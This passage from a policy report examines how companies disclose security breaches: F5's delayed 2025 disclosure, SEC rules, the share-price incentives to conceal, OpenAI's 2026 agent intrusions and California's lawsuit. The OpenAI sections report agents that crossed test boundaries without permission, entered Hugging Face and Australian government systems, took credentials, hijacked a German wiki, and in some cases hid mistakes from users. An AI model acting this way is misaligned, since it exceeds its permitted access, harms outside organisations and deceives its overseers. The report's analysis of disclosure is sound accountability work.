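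The more serious problem is the incidents that nobody discloses. Even if every accusation the companies have published is accurate and useful, the public will get a distorted picture if it hears about every Chinese copying campaign but only some of the break-ins. It might conclude that foreign cheating is the main danger to American models and that the companies' own security is a smaller one. A developer could avoid this by applying the same disclosure threshold to both kinds of incident. If 16,000 suspicious requests that may have yielded nothing warrant a public post within about two months, so does an intruder reading the staff's research discussions.

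## F5's delayed disclosure in 2025: national security and the market

F5 makes network equipment and software. Its BIG-IP products sit between the internet and an organisation's servers, where they direct traffic and block attacks. In August 2025 the company discovered that hackers working for a foreign state had broken into its systems. With the US Justice Department's approval, it waited more than two months to tell the public. The hackers stole source code and information about weaknesses in F5's products, and they might steal the same kinds of material from an AI developer. As a listed company, F5 had to follow a disclosure rule that has also covered Anthropic since Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026.

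### From August to October

F5 learned of the intruder on 9 August, according to its *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). By then the intruder had long had access to the systems where F5 develops BIG-IP and where its engineers keep technical knowledge. The intruder had copied parts of the BIG-IP source code and information about unannounced flaws that F5 was still working on. Some of the copied files described how a small percentage of customers had set up their equipment.

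F5 said it knew of no undisclosed flaws that were critical or would let an attacker run code remotely, and of no attacks using any undisclosed flaw. It had also found no sign that the intruder had tampered with its software, and outside security firms had checked that conclusion. Tampering could have spread the attack to customers through ordinary updates.

On 12 September the Justice Department determined that delaying public disclosure was warranted. The filing gives no reason. CyberScoop's *F5 discloses breach tied to nation-state threat actor* attributes the delay to "ongoing law enforcement considerations", but under the SEC's rule an investigation alone does not justify a delay.

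F5 filed its notice on 15 October and posted information for customers. It also released fixes for flaws across its products, according to *F5 Security Incident And Critical Updates* (2025), an advisory from the Western Australian government's security operations centre. The same day, CISA issued an emergency directive telling US federal agencies to update and harden their F5 systems immediately, according to a summary by the security company Wiz. F5's shares fell 5 percent that day, according to Investing.com's *F5 stock falls after disclosure of nation-state cyberattack* (2025).

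### The SEC's four-day rule

The SEC adopted the rule in 2023 as Item 1.05 of Form 8-K. A listed company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. It can leave out technical details, such as the method of attack, if disclosing them would interfere with its response.

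The company can wait longer if the Attorney General finds that immediate disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety and tells the SEC so in writing. The first delay can last up to 30 days, and the Attorney General can extend it by up to 30 more. In extraordinary circumstances, a risk to national security can justify up to a further 60. To delay beyond these 120 days, the company would need special permission from the SEC. Embarrassment or harm to the company's share price is not grounds for a delay.

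The four days start when the company judges the incident to be material, not when it discovers it. The SEC requires companies to make that judgment without unreasonable delay, but sets no number of days. F5 took 67 days from discovery to disclosure, and the Justice Department made its decision on day 34. F5 did not state in the filing when it judged the breach material. If it used one full 30-day delay, its original deadline was about 15 September, so it would have made the judgment around 9 September, a month after finding the intruder.

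So the government's decision probably accounts for only about half of F5's delay. F5 may have needed the first month to find out what the intruder had copied. But an AI developer that suspects its weights were stolen and can't prove it could take much longer to reach a judgment, and probably nobody would challenge the delay unless the suspicion leaked.

### What a government gains from waiting

A government may want a company to keep quiet about a breach for several reasons, and some of them stop applying sooner than others.

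The government may want to delay disclosure so it can watch the intruder. Hackers who think nobody has noticed them tend to keep using the same servers and tools, which can lead investigators to other victims. This reason no longer applies once the intruder realises it has been noticed. F5 says it began containing the intruder promptly, and a capable intruder that loses access can guess why. By mid-September there was probably little left to watch on F5's network, although the FBI may have been following the same group elsewhere.

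A government may also need to protect a source. If it learned about a break-in from an informant or an intercepted message, an announcement soon afterwards could help the intruder work out how the government knew. The danger to an informant can last for years, but a company can usually reduce it by not explaining how it discovered the breach. F5's filing left out that explanation, and Google's 2010 announcement did not mention the surveillance records that its intruders had reportedly reached.

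Assessing the damage also takes time. Officials needed to know which agencies used the affected equipment and what an attacker could do with the stolen information. A few weeks of secrecy would have let them find out before the intruder knew they were looking. This reason for delay weakens as officials answer the main questions. F5 was still investigating when it disclosed the breach, and a government should not wait for every answer either, because an investigation can continue indefinitely.

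The most convincing reason for F5 to delay disclosure was to fix the flaws first. The intruder had information about weaknesses in equipment that customers were still using, and customers could not install fixes until F5 had made them. Once the fixes were available, protecting customers became a reason to disclose, since they would hurry to install the fixes only if they knew why it was urgent.

Finally, a government may want a delay for diplomatic reasons, such as to raise the matter privately with the country responsible, prepare sanctions or avoid a quarrel before a summit. This reason is the most open to abuse because a government can nearly always point to an upcoming meeting. It mostly justifies withholding the culprit's name. F5 blamed a "highly sophisticated nation-state threat actor" without naming the country, so the US government could still decide when to accuse anyone.

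National security is therefore a good reason to delay an announcement and omit some details, but a poor reason never to disclose a breach. The need to watch the intruders, assess the damage and make repairs usually stops justifying secrecy within months, and a company can often protect a source or a diplomatic plan by leaving a sentence out of the announcement.

A theft of weights would differ because the government might still want to watch the thief after the developer had shut them out, to find out where the copy was and who else had it. That could take longer than the 120 days the Attorney General can grant, and the SEC would then have to decide whether to allow more time.

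The rule's best feature is that the Justice Department, rather than the company, decides whether national security requires silence. OpenAI's executives made that judgment themselves in 2023, whereas F5's managers had to persuade the department. The department is an imperfect judge because its investigators have their own interest in keeping a case quiet, but it doesn't lose customers when a breach becomes public.

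### The customers who were not told

One objection to the delay is that F5's customers stayed exposed while the people most able to exploit the flaws already knew about them. Sophos' *F5 network compromised* explains that the stolen information could help attackers write programs to break into F5 devices. It cites a warning from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that attackers who got in might steal passwords, move through the network, copy data and keep their access.

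Even without the fixes, customers could have blocked access to the devices' administration pages from the internet and watched the devices more closely. Sophos adds that some of the affected devices had reached the end of support, meaning that F5 no longer maintains them. Their owners might need months to buy and install replacements, so they gained little from the wait for October's fixes and lost two months of preparation.

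An announcement in August would also have carried risks. The intruder would have known that its information would soon lose its value, and might have rushed to use it on as many targets as possible. Other hackers would have learned that BIG-IP had unpatched flaws, though not where to look. Some customers would have protected themselves, but many organisations are slow to act even when they can install a fix, and they would have faced more attackers while no fix was available.

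There is little evidence that the delay hurt anyone. F5 said it knew of no attacks using the undisclosed flaws, and WASOC said it had received no reports of any on Western Australian government networks. But both statements date from about the time of the disclosure, when most customers had only just learned that they should look for such attacks. A state that wanted to keep its access secret might also have used a flaw on only a few targets.

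The delay was probably justified if F5 was working on the fixes as fast as it could. Outsiders can't be sure that it was, because the fixes came with F5's regular quarterly security notification, and F5 may have chosen the date to fit that schedule. If the engineers had finished in September, F5 should have published then.

F5's treatment of the customers whose set-up details the intruder had taken is harder to defend. On 15 October F5 was still reviewing the files and said it would contact affected customers "as appropriate". These were a small percentage of its customers, so F5 could have warned them privately. It may not have identified them all by then, but it could have started with those it had. The SEC's restrictions on selective disclosure mainly cover tips to investors, and they let a company share information with people who agree to keep it confidential.

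### How share prices react

A falling share price is the most measurable cost of disclosing a breach. Economists estimate it with event studies, which compare a company's stock returns around an announcement with the returns expected without it, usually based on how the rest of the market moved.

Tosun, in *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity*, studied companies disclosing a hack for the first time. Their daily returns were lower than expected, and trading increased as investors sold. The reaction was short-lived, and Google searches suggest that a burst of attention caused it. But the companies' policies changed for up to five years, so a board that worries mainly about the first week of trading may be giving too little weight to the longer-term effects.

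*Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) is the most relevant study for a company considering whether to withhold news of an attack. Amir and colleagues compared attacks that companies disclosed voluntarily with attacks that companies withheld and outsiders later discovered. Share values fell by about 3.6 percent in the month a withheld attack was discovered, and by 0.7 percent when the company had disclosed the attack. They concluded that companies under-report attacks, and suggested that regulators consider stricter disclosure rules if they want investors to hear about them.

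F5's shares fell further in a day than either group's did on average in a month, even though F5 announced the breach itself. F5 sells security, so it had more to lose from a break-in than most companies. An AI developer might also have more to lose, because its model is the main thing it sells. But its customers can keep using the model after someone has copied it, and many might not care about the theft.

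A falling share price is also not simply a harm to avoid, because delaying disclosure affects which shareholders bear the loss. Investors who bought F5 shares between 9 August and 14 October paid a price that did not reflect the breach, and the people who sold to them got more than they otherwise would have.

Glancy Law's *F5, Inc*, a notice from a firm that represents shareholders, describes a suit against F5 on behalf of investors who bought its shares between 28 October 2024 and 27 October 2025. According to a law-firm notice carried by Webull, the complaint challenges both F5's assurances about the quality of its security and the timing of its disclosures. These are allegations, and law firms publish such notices to attract clients. But the suit shows that a company with official permission to delay disclosure may still have to defend what it told investors in the meantime.

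### When silence pays

Suppose a company cares only about its share price. If it discloses a breach now, it loses an amount D. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless someone exposes the breach, in which case it loses a larger amount E. If the chance of exposure is p, the expected cost of silence is p × E, so silence pays when

p < D / E

With the averages from Amir and colleagues, D is 0.7 percent of the company's value and E is 3.6 percent, so D divided by E is about 0.19. A company that took these numbers at face value would stay silent whenever it thought the chance of exposure was below 19 percent.

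Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offer price in November 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Disclosing a breach would cost its shareholders about $7.7 billion at the study's average, while later exposure of a concealed breach would cost them about $40 billion. If the chance of exposure were 10 percent, silence would have an expected cost of about $4 billion, nearly $4 billion less than disclosure, and so would look like the better choice.

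The chance that a quiet theft of weights is exposed may well be below 19 percent. Criminals who steal customer records often reveal the theft by selling them, but RAND's interviews suggested that top-tier state attacks rarely become public. So developers have the strongest financial reason to stay silent about some of the thefts that governments and other developers most need to know about.

Fines would not easily change this. If the chance of exposure were 5 percent, being caught would have to cost 14 percent of the company's value before hiding a breach became more expensive, on average, than disclosing it. The market loss would be 3.6 percent at the study's average, so the fine would have to make up the other 10.4 percent, or about $114 billion for Anthropic. Making exposure more likely seems much more practical. At the study's figures, the chance would need to rise only to about one in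 five. Outside audits and protection for employees who report a hidden breach could achieve that.

### Why the study does not prove that honesty pays

The gap between 0.7 and 3.6 percent may reflect how serious the withheld attacks were, rather than a penalty for hiding them. The companies in the study chose which attacks to disclose, and they may have withheld the worst ones, which might have been expensive even if announced at once. Amir and Levi's *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber Attacks?*, an earlier version of the study, has as its main hypothesis that companies withhold the more serious attacks.

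This could raise the threshold considerably. Suppose a serious breach would cost a company 3 percent if it disclosed promptly and 3.6 percent if someone exposed it later. Concealment would add only 0.6 points, and the threshold would rise from 19 percent to 83 percent. The company would save money on average by staying silent unless its chance of being caught was above 83 percent. Selection therefore weakens the inference, because the true incentive to hide a serious breach may be stronger than the averages suggest.

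The study also could not include attacks that nobody ever discovered. If outsiders tend to discover the most damaging attacks, the average decline for withheld attacks overstates what a typical hidden breach would cost when it came out. The estimates are also somewhat unstable. In the earlier version, the decline for withheld attacks was about 2.6 percent, which would raise the simple threshold to 27 percent if the cost of disclosure stayed at 0.7 percent.

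The comparison is still good evidence that companies hide some attacks that investors would care about, but it can't be used to estimate how much a company would save by disclosing a particular breach. The study predates the SEC's four-day rule. A listed company that hides a material breach today breaks that rule, so exposure could bring an SEC case and more shareholder suits on top of the market's reaction.

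### How the rule reaches AI developers

The rule does not require private companies to file a Form 8-K, which is one reason OpenAI had no duty to announce its 2023 breach. They still can't lie about a breach to people buying their shares. The state laws on frontier AI cover some private developers, but the reports they require go to governments.

Other AI developers, such as Alphabet's Google, belong to listed groups, which have to judge whether an incident matters to investors in the whole group. SpaceX, which develops the Grok models alongside its rockets and satellites, listed in June 2026 at about $1.77 trillion, according to The Tech Portal. A theft that cost it $5 billion would equal about 0.3 percent of its value. A small percentage does not by itself make a theft immaterial, because the SEC expects companies to also consider effects that are hard to quantify, such as harm to their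 reputation. But a group with large businesses outside AI can more easily argue that stolen weights are immaterial, even if the theft is just as dangerous to the public.

On 26 October, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the document required before a public share offering, and its shares began trading less than a month later, on 19 November. The Washington Post reported Cathedral's intrusion on the day of the filing, and the Turkish newspaper Sabah noted the coincidence. Investors could therefore read about a real break-in at Anthropic and the company's own account of its risks on the same day.

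According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned that hackers could obtain proprietary information, including information about its models. The company said the culprits could be states or insiders, and that someone might take a job there under a false identity or outsiders might pressure its staff.

Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed initial training of a new frontier model for more than a month while it improved its protections against the theft of weights and intellectual property, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The delay was a precaution, and Hindustan Times mentions no theft. The disclosure is still useful because outsiders can learn from it that Anthropic had considered its existing protections inadequate for the next model and was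 willing to delay training to improve them. Diario Popular's *Anthropic advirtió el peligro de su IA* adds that the company warned it might pause again.

The filing also describes Anthropic's models getting into outside systems during tests. Anthropic had disclosed such incidents in July, although Hindustan Times calls the filing's account new. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also cites the 2025 misuse of Claude Code by Chinese state-sponsored hackers, but that misuse did not involve the weights.

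Warnings in a share-offering document carry some legal weight, even though they can read like boilerplate. A company can mislead investors by describing something as a possibility when it has already happened, and shareholders have sued over this. Anthropic therefore had more reason to be careful in the filing than in a statement to a reporter. This makes it less likely that Anthropic knew of a theft of its weights and concealed it, though the filing can't rule out a theft the company had not noticed.

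Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes a further warning that a serious safety incident involving any frontier AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. A weight theft at one developer could have the same effect, which would give other developers a financial reason to hope the victim kept quiet. But they might also win some of the victim's customers, so it's hard to predict whether the news would raise or lower their share prices.

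Now that Anthropic is listed, it would have to disclose a theft of its leading model's weights within four business days of judging the theft material, unless the Attorney General allowed a delay. It would struggle to argue that such a theft didn't matter to investors, because it has no other major business, such as search or rockets. It could more plausibly argue that it was still investigating whether a theft had occurred.

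Public shareholders have little power to demand answers in the meantime. The Tech Portal reports that the co-founders control 50.1 percent of the vote through a special share and that a trust elects four of the seven directors. An ordinary shareholder who distrusts the company's security can sell, but selling helps only if the share price doesn't already reflect the bad news.

Employees may be in a better position. Anthropic's co-founders must wait up to a year to sell their shares, but other employees could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day of trading. Anyone who knew about a hidden breach would have an obvious reason to sell early, though doing so would be illegal. In a follow-up study, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading at companies that had withheld news of cyberattacks. Managers were less likely to trade ahead of the news when state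 law clearly required them to report an attack than when disclosure was left to their discretion.

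## OpenAI's agent break-ins of 2026 and public trust

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing got onto the internet and into other organisations' computer systems without permission. This time OpenAI was responsible for the intrusions rather than the victim, but it faced the same choices about whom to tell, when, and in how much detail.

Most of the security reasons for staying silent after a weight theft did not apply to these incidents. OpenAI had no foreign spy to watch and no stolen copy that buyers might find through an announcement, and it knew who was responsible once it had traced the activity. The organisations its agents had entered could also use the news to fix a vulnerability or replace passwords. These incidents should therefore have been easy to disclose quickly. A developer that was slow to disclose them would probably be slower to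 disclose a theft, when it could also cite national security.

The cases are a worse guide to how much trust a developer would lose by disclosing a theft. OpenAI had to admit that it had wronged others, whereas people may sympathise with a developer robbed by a foreign government, so admitting a theft would probably damage trust less. Anger about late disclosure would probably be more similar, because people who hear late have much the same complaint in both situations.

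### Hugging Face and the demand for logs

The model-sharing site Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outside party had got into its systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. On 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the agent was its own. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI maintains that it did not know it had lost control of the agent until Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. So the victim detected the break-in and disclosed it before the responsible company did.

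On 10 August, 29 members of Congress sent OpenAI 23 questions and asked it to publish its detailed logs of what the agents had done. Their letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) was much more direct about disclosure than the one senators sent after news of the 2023 breach. They asked how often in the past year an agent had acted outside its authorised limits, and how many of those events OpenAI had disclosed to a government, an affected organisation or the public. They also asked what rules OpenAI had for telling law enforcement, other developers and foreign governments, and whether it had followed them.

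OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, but did not provide the logs. It referred the members to its own presentation and blog post, to technical reports from Hugging Face and the software company JFrog, and to outside investigations by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Two days later, Greg Casar, the Texas congressman who had led the first letter, wrote back that the reply was insufficient and pointed out that OpenAI had not named in it any law enforcement or government agency it had told about the attack (Casar, 2026).

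Casar also complained that the August reports described an attack "far larger than your initial disclosures suggested". About 700 agents had taken part. Agents had first crossed OpenAI's internet boundary on 26 May, seven weeks before Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after its security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July.

A first statement made within days is bound to be incomplete, and punishing companies for that would be a mistake, since they would then wait until they knew everything. But the warnings of June and July were in OpenAI's own records, so the company could have found and mentioned them well before the end of August.

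The outside investigations make only part of OpenAI's account more credible. OpenAI chose the investigators and gave them six days of supervised access. They did not see all of the models' output and could study only the period from 26 June to 13 July, so they could not examine what agents did in May or a reported compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July.

Casar was right about those limits, but publishing the logs would be a drastic remedy. The records of a successful attack may contain working attack methods, passwords and Hugging Face's private data, and someone would have to remove this material first. OpenAI could have met most of his objection by giving the investigators more time and letting them choose which months to examine. A developer whose weights had been stolen would face similar demands and have even more reason to keep the raw records private,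 because they would show how to reach the weights.

### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI identified the intrusion in mid-August. On 10 September, 84 days after the access, it told the Australian government by e-mailing a public mailbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public about the intrusion on 24 September at the United Nations in New York.

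OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached any patient's records. The site's design supports this, since Australian officials say it contains only aggregate statistics and is separate from the systems that handle individual claims (News, *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites*, 2026). However, the agent took internal files and credentials and left its own files behind.

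In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, said the company found the intrusion while reviewing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of old data, with AI selecting material for people to examine. He admitted that OpenAI should have been "a lot faster".

The size of the review explains why OpenAI took so long to find the intrusion, but not why it took so long to report it. If mid-August means the 15th, OpenAI was unaware of the intrusion for about 58 of the 84 days and knew about it for the other 26. Better monitoring could have shortened the first period, while a strict reporting rule could have shortened only the second, unless the rule also pushed OpenAI to look sooner.

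OpenAI had also found activity at three other Australian bodies. It told the Victorian Department of Health on 10 September, the New South Wales crime statistics bureau on 18 September, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). The last notification was the least urgent, because the agents had failed to bypass access controls at the Institute and the data they downloaded appears to have been public.

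The Victorian case shows how delaying disclosure can prolong a risk. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports OpenAI's description of an exposed access key that its agents had found and used to query the department's reporting system. OpenAI was unsure how much of the information involved was meant to be private. But during the weeks when OpenAI knew about the key and the department apparently did not, anybody else could have found it too. A developer that delays telling its peers how an intruder got in leaves them similarly exposed.

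Albanese criticised how the notice was sent as well as the delay. A message to a general mailbox may wait for days before anyone recognises how serious it is, and the wrong people may read it first. Both problems would be much worse if the message reported stolen weights. A developer can avoid them by agreeing on a named contact and a secure channel with each government in advance, which takes very little effort.

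OpenAI published its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), on 28 September. The company wrote that it "should have handled our response better", named all four bodies, and promised a taskforce of independent Australian experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules before the end of the year. The apology gave a fuller account than the government had, but it came only after the prime minister had made the Medicare intrusion world news.

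### Singapore's request for immediate notice

On 13 October K. Shanmugam, Singapore's coordinating minister for national security, said his country and others had asked the major AI companies to share details of incidents immediately, so that governments could follow events in real time. Two days later Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert affected organisations in Singapore at once when it was "confident that we've identified something". He would not commit to a deadline in hours or days, and said OpenAI was waiting to see whether Singapore would set one.

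How soon governments hear about a breach depends largely on when OpenAI becomes confident. The company could keep Lehane's promise and still take a month to become confident, much as a listed company can take its time deciding that a breach is material. Lehane fairly pointed out that some governments want a thorough analysis while others want to hear as soon as the company does. OpenAI could satisfy both by sending a few lines, marked as unconfirmed, when it has a credible suspicion, and the full analysis when that is ready.

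Early notices will sometimes be wrong, but a government that receives one can check it against its own records, which may settle the question faster than the developer could alone. A false alarm also does little damage if the report is confidential, while a public one could needlessly frighten customers and investors.

Lehane also said that, for incidents found in its continuing review, OpenAI lets the affected organisation decide whether to be named publicly, and otherwise publishes a general account of what happened and how it responded. Google similarly declined in 2010 to name the other targets of its attackers. An organisation may need time to check its systems, or may reasonably not want other hackers to learn that it was easy to break into.

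However, keeping a victim anonymous also makes the developer's account harder to check. Outsiders can't ask "a government agency in Asia" whether it got the e-mail on the date OpenAI gives. A regulator that knew the victims' names could confirm such details without publishing the names. Weight theft usually wouldn't raise the question of whether to name the victim, unless the thief got in through a contractor or a cloud company, because the main victim would be the developer itself.

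### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The suit was the first by a state over the agents' attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and created a public nuisance, which in California means harm to a whole community or a considerable number of people. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

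California alleges that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as "only one of 80 known incidents", which could suggest 80 similar attacks. But IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that OpenAI reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have been trivial.

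OpenAI could have published the number first, with a breakdown of how many agents had reached the internet, how many had entered someone else's system and how many had done any damage. Instead, it gave the number only to a law enforcement office that was investigating the company and could sue it. That office was unlikely to keep the number confidential, and it got to choose when and how the public heard it.

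California Attorney General Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding "the full universe of incidents known to the company". He alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that the office was joining a coalition of 15 states making similar demands for information.

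OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab had identified. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) has the fullest version of his defence, in which he called the company's response extensive and transparent, citing the technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a new framework for identifying misbehaving agents. OpenAI published a good deal after July, but its reports on Hugging Face don't address the complaint that it was holding back the other incidents.

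The fines may be small. California asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court treated each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named OpenAI entities would owe $400,000 in total. The total could be far larger if the court counted violations another way, such as by the number of people the company misled. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change how it tests its models. Those demands would probably hurt the company more than the fines.

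### Whether owning up pays

A cynical executive at another AI company could conclude from the suit that it is better to say nothing. California based its complaint partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, and the figure of 80 also came from OpenAI, which had it only because it searched its old training data.

Counting incidents penalises companies that look for them. OpenAI found the Australian intrusions by going back through 50 petabytes of records. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports that METR told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on prompts to restrain them. Companies may therefore differ a lot in how much of their agents' misbehaviour they notice, and the one with the fewest recorded incidents may simply have the weakest monitoring. A low number of recorded break-ins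 may also reflect weak monitoring.

Bonta said in September that his office was examining Anthropic as well as OpenAI, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Anthropic had announced in July that its systems had broken into three outside companies, but when California sued in November, it sued only OpenAI. This is mildly encouraging for companies that disclose such incidents, although Anthropic had far fewer known incidents and Bonta could still sue it.

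Psychologists have studied a more general form of the question under the name "stealing thunder", which means revealing your own failing before an opponent can. In *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials* (1993), Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle gave 257 students one of three versions of a criminal trial. One version left out a damaging fact about the defendant, in another the prosecutor revealed it, and in the third the defence lawyer mentioned it before the prosecutor did. The fact did significantly less harm to the defendant when the defence raised it first. A second experiment, with 148 students and a civil trial, had the same result, and the researchers' analysis suggested that the side that disclosed the damaging fact had gained credibility.

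Arpan and Roskos-Ewoldsen applied the idea to organisations in *Stealing Thunder* (2005). Participants in their experiment found an organisation more credible when it disclosed a crisis itself than when somebody else broke the news. Those who found the organisation credible also tended to see the crisis as less severe.

These experiments support disclosing a breach that is going to come out anyway. They are much weaker evidence for disclosing a breach that might stay secret, because a company that keeps it secret loses no public trust. The share-price study by Amir and colleagues has the same limitation. Repeated admissions may also affect trust differently from the single one in an experiment. The first may make a company seem honest, but by the tenth people may conclude, perhaps correctly, that it can't control its systems.

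OpenAI's record is a poor test of stealing thunder because others usually disclosed the most important incidents first. According to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki in the spring, and that OpenAI officials had known but chosen not to disclose it. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a software package repository, only after others had reported it.

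| Incident | When OpenAI told the affected party | How the public heard |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Hugging Face found the intrusion and told OpenAI | Hugging Face, 16 July; OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July |
| German wiki | Not reported | Reuters, early September |
| Medicare statistics | 10 September | Albanese, 24 September |
| Victorian Department of Health | 10 September | OpenAI, 28 September |
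| New South Wales crime statistics | 18 September | OpenAI, 28 September |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | 24 September | OpenAI, 28 September |

OpenAI therefore gave up most of the credibility it might have gained by disclosing the break-ins first, and it was still sued. Staying silent was also risky because the agents left traces in other people's systems, where the owners or a researcher could find them. A developer whose weights had been quietly copied would have a better chance of keeping the theft secret, so fear of lawsuits like California's may discourage disclosure more in that case than it did in OpenAI's.

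Regulators could change that calculation by reducing penalties for incidents that a company reports promptly and increasing them for incidents it conceals. They would still have to punish the underlying negligence, or companies could escape penalties for it just by disclosing the incident.

Public trust also involves more than a company's reputation. People ought to trust a developer less if its security is bad, so a disclosure that lowers their trust in such a developer has worked as it should. Bonta's charge of deception rests largely on the gap between OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control and what the agents later did. A developer that had boasted about how well it guarded its weights would be in the same position if they were stolen. It would do better to admit the limits of its security beforehand, as Anthropic did in its August risk report.

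### Reporting minor incidents

A reasonable objection is that if companies announced every small failure, the serious ones could get lost. Axios reported on 26 September that tens of thousands of incidents were under review. If there were 20,000 and OpenAI published a page about each, someone who spent five minutes per page would need about ten months of full-time work to read them all. Most of the pages would probably describe nothing worse than an agent trying a link it shouldn't have. Developers also constantly face failed logins and phishing e-mails, and nobody would benefit from a press release about each one.

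OpenAI has nonetheless moved towards disclosing more. On 16 September it published a framework for reporting misalignment, meaning model behaviour that departs from what the developers intended. An incident can qualify even if it harmed no one and is not part of a pattern, according to AFP's *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026), and OpenAI said it would lean towards transparency "even when significance is uncertain". Employees can report incidents to senior safety and alignment staff, who decide whether to investigate further.

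OpenAI adopted the framework after its handling of the German wiki episode showed the danger of letting a company decide which incidents are minor. It said it had not disclosed the episode because it wasn't a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* adds that the episode did not fit neatly into the categories of the European code OpenAI had signed. OpenAI's two reasons may have been sincere, but agents taking over a stranger's website would interest most outsiders, and a repeated incident can be more worrying because it suggests that earlier fixes failed.

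The concern about flooding applies only to what a company publishes. It is no reason to delay notifying an affected organisation, which would receive only the notices about its own systems. OpenAI could still publish a monthly count of incidents by type, a searchable list with a short entry for each, and a full report on those that reached someone else's systems. Readers could then find the serious cases without having to trust that the company had left nothing else out. A developer could report intrusions into its own network in the same way.

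Someone outside OpenAI should help set the thresholds. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. The article also reports that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot had disclosed incidents months after they happened, so a shared standard would be useful beyond OpenAI.

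The six reports that OpenAI released with the framework show why the choice of incidents matters. They covered models that hid mistakes from users or uploaded files to the internet without being asked, and AFP judged that none had had significant consequences. The much larger Medicare intrusion was not among them, although OpenAI had told the Australian government about it six days earlier. OpenAI may have left it out so that Australia could investigate first and decide whether to be named. OpenAI did warn that the six reports did not reflect the full range or severity of what it knew, but it could have added that one of its agents had entered a government system and that it would say more once that government agreed.

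## Laws that require reports to governments rather than to the public

Lawmakers have tried a compromise between announcing a breach and hiding it, in which the developer reports a serious incident to a public authority that keeps the report confidential. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for developers of the most capable models, and companies that sign the European Union's code of practice accept a similar duty. A confidential report still gives officials a chance to act, and it avoids many of the dangers of an announcement because it shouldn't help a thief find buyers or move a share price. But the three state laws cover almost no thefts of model weights.

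### What California requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). These developers must report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours.

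The report must give only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved a model the company was using internally. The developer may amend the report when it learns more, but doesn't have to. Nobody can obtain the report with a public records request. Cal OES or the attorney general may pass it to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, security and public safety.

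From 1 January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about these incidents. Serious cases will be hard to keep anonymous, because so few companies train models this large that reporters could call all of them after even a brief mention of a stolen model.

### Why a stolen model does not count

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident as any one of four things:

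- Someone accesses, modifies or exfiltrates a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this "results in death or bodily injury".
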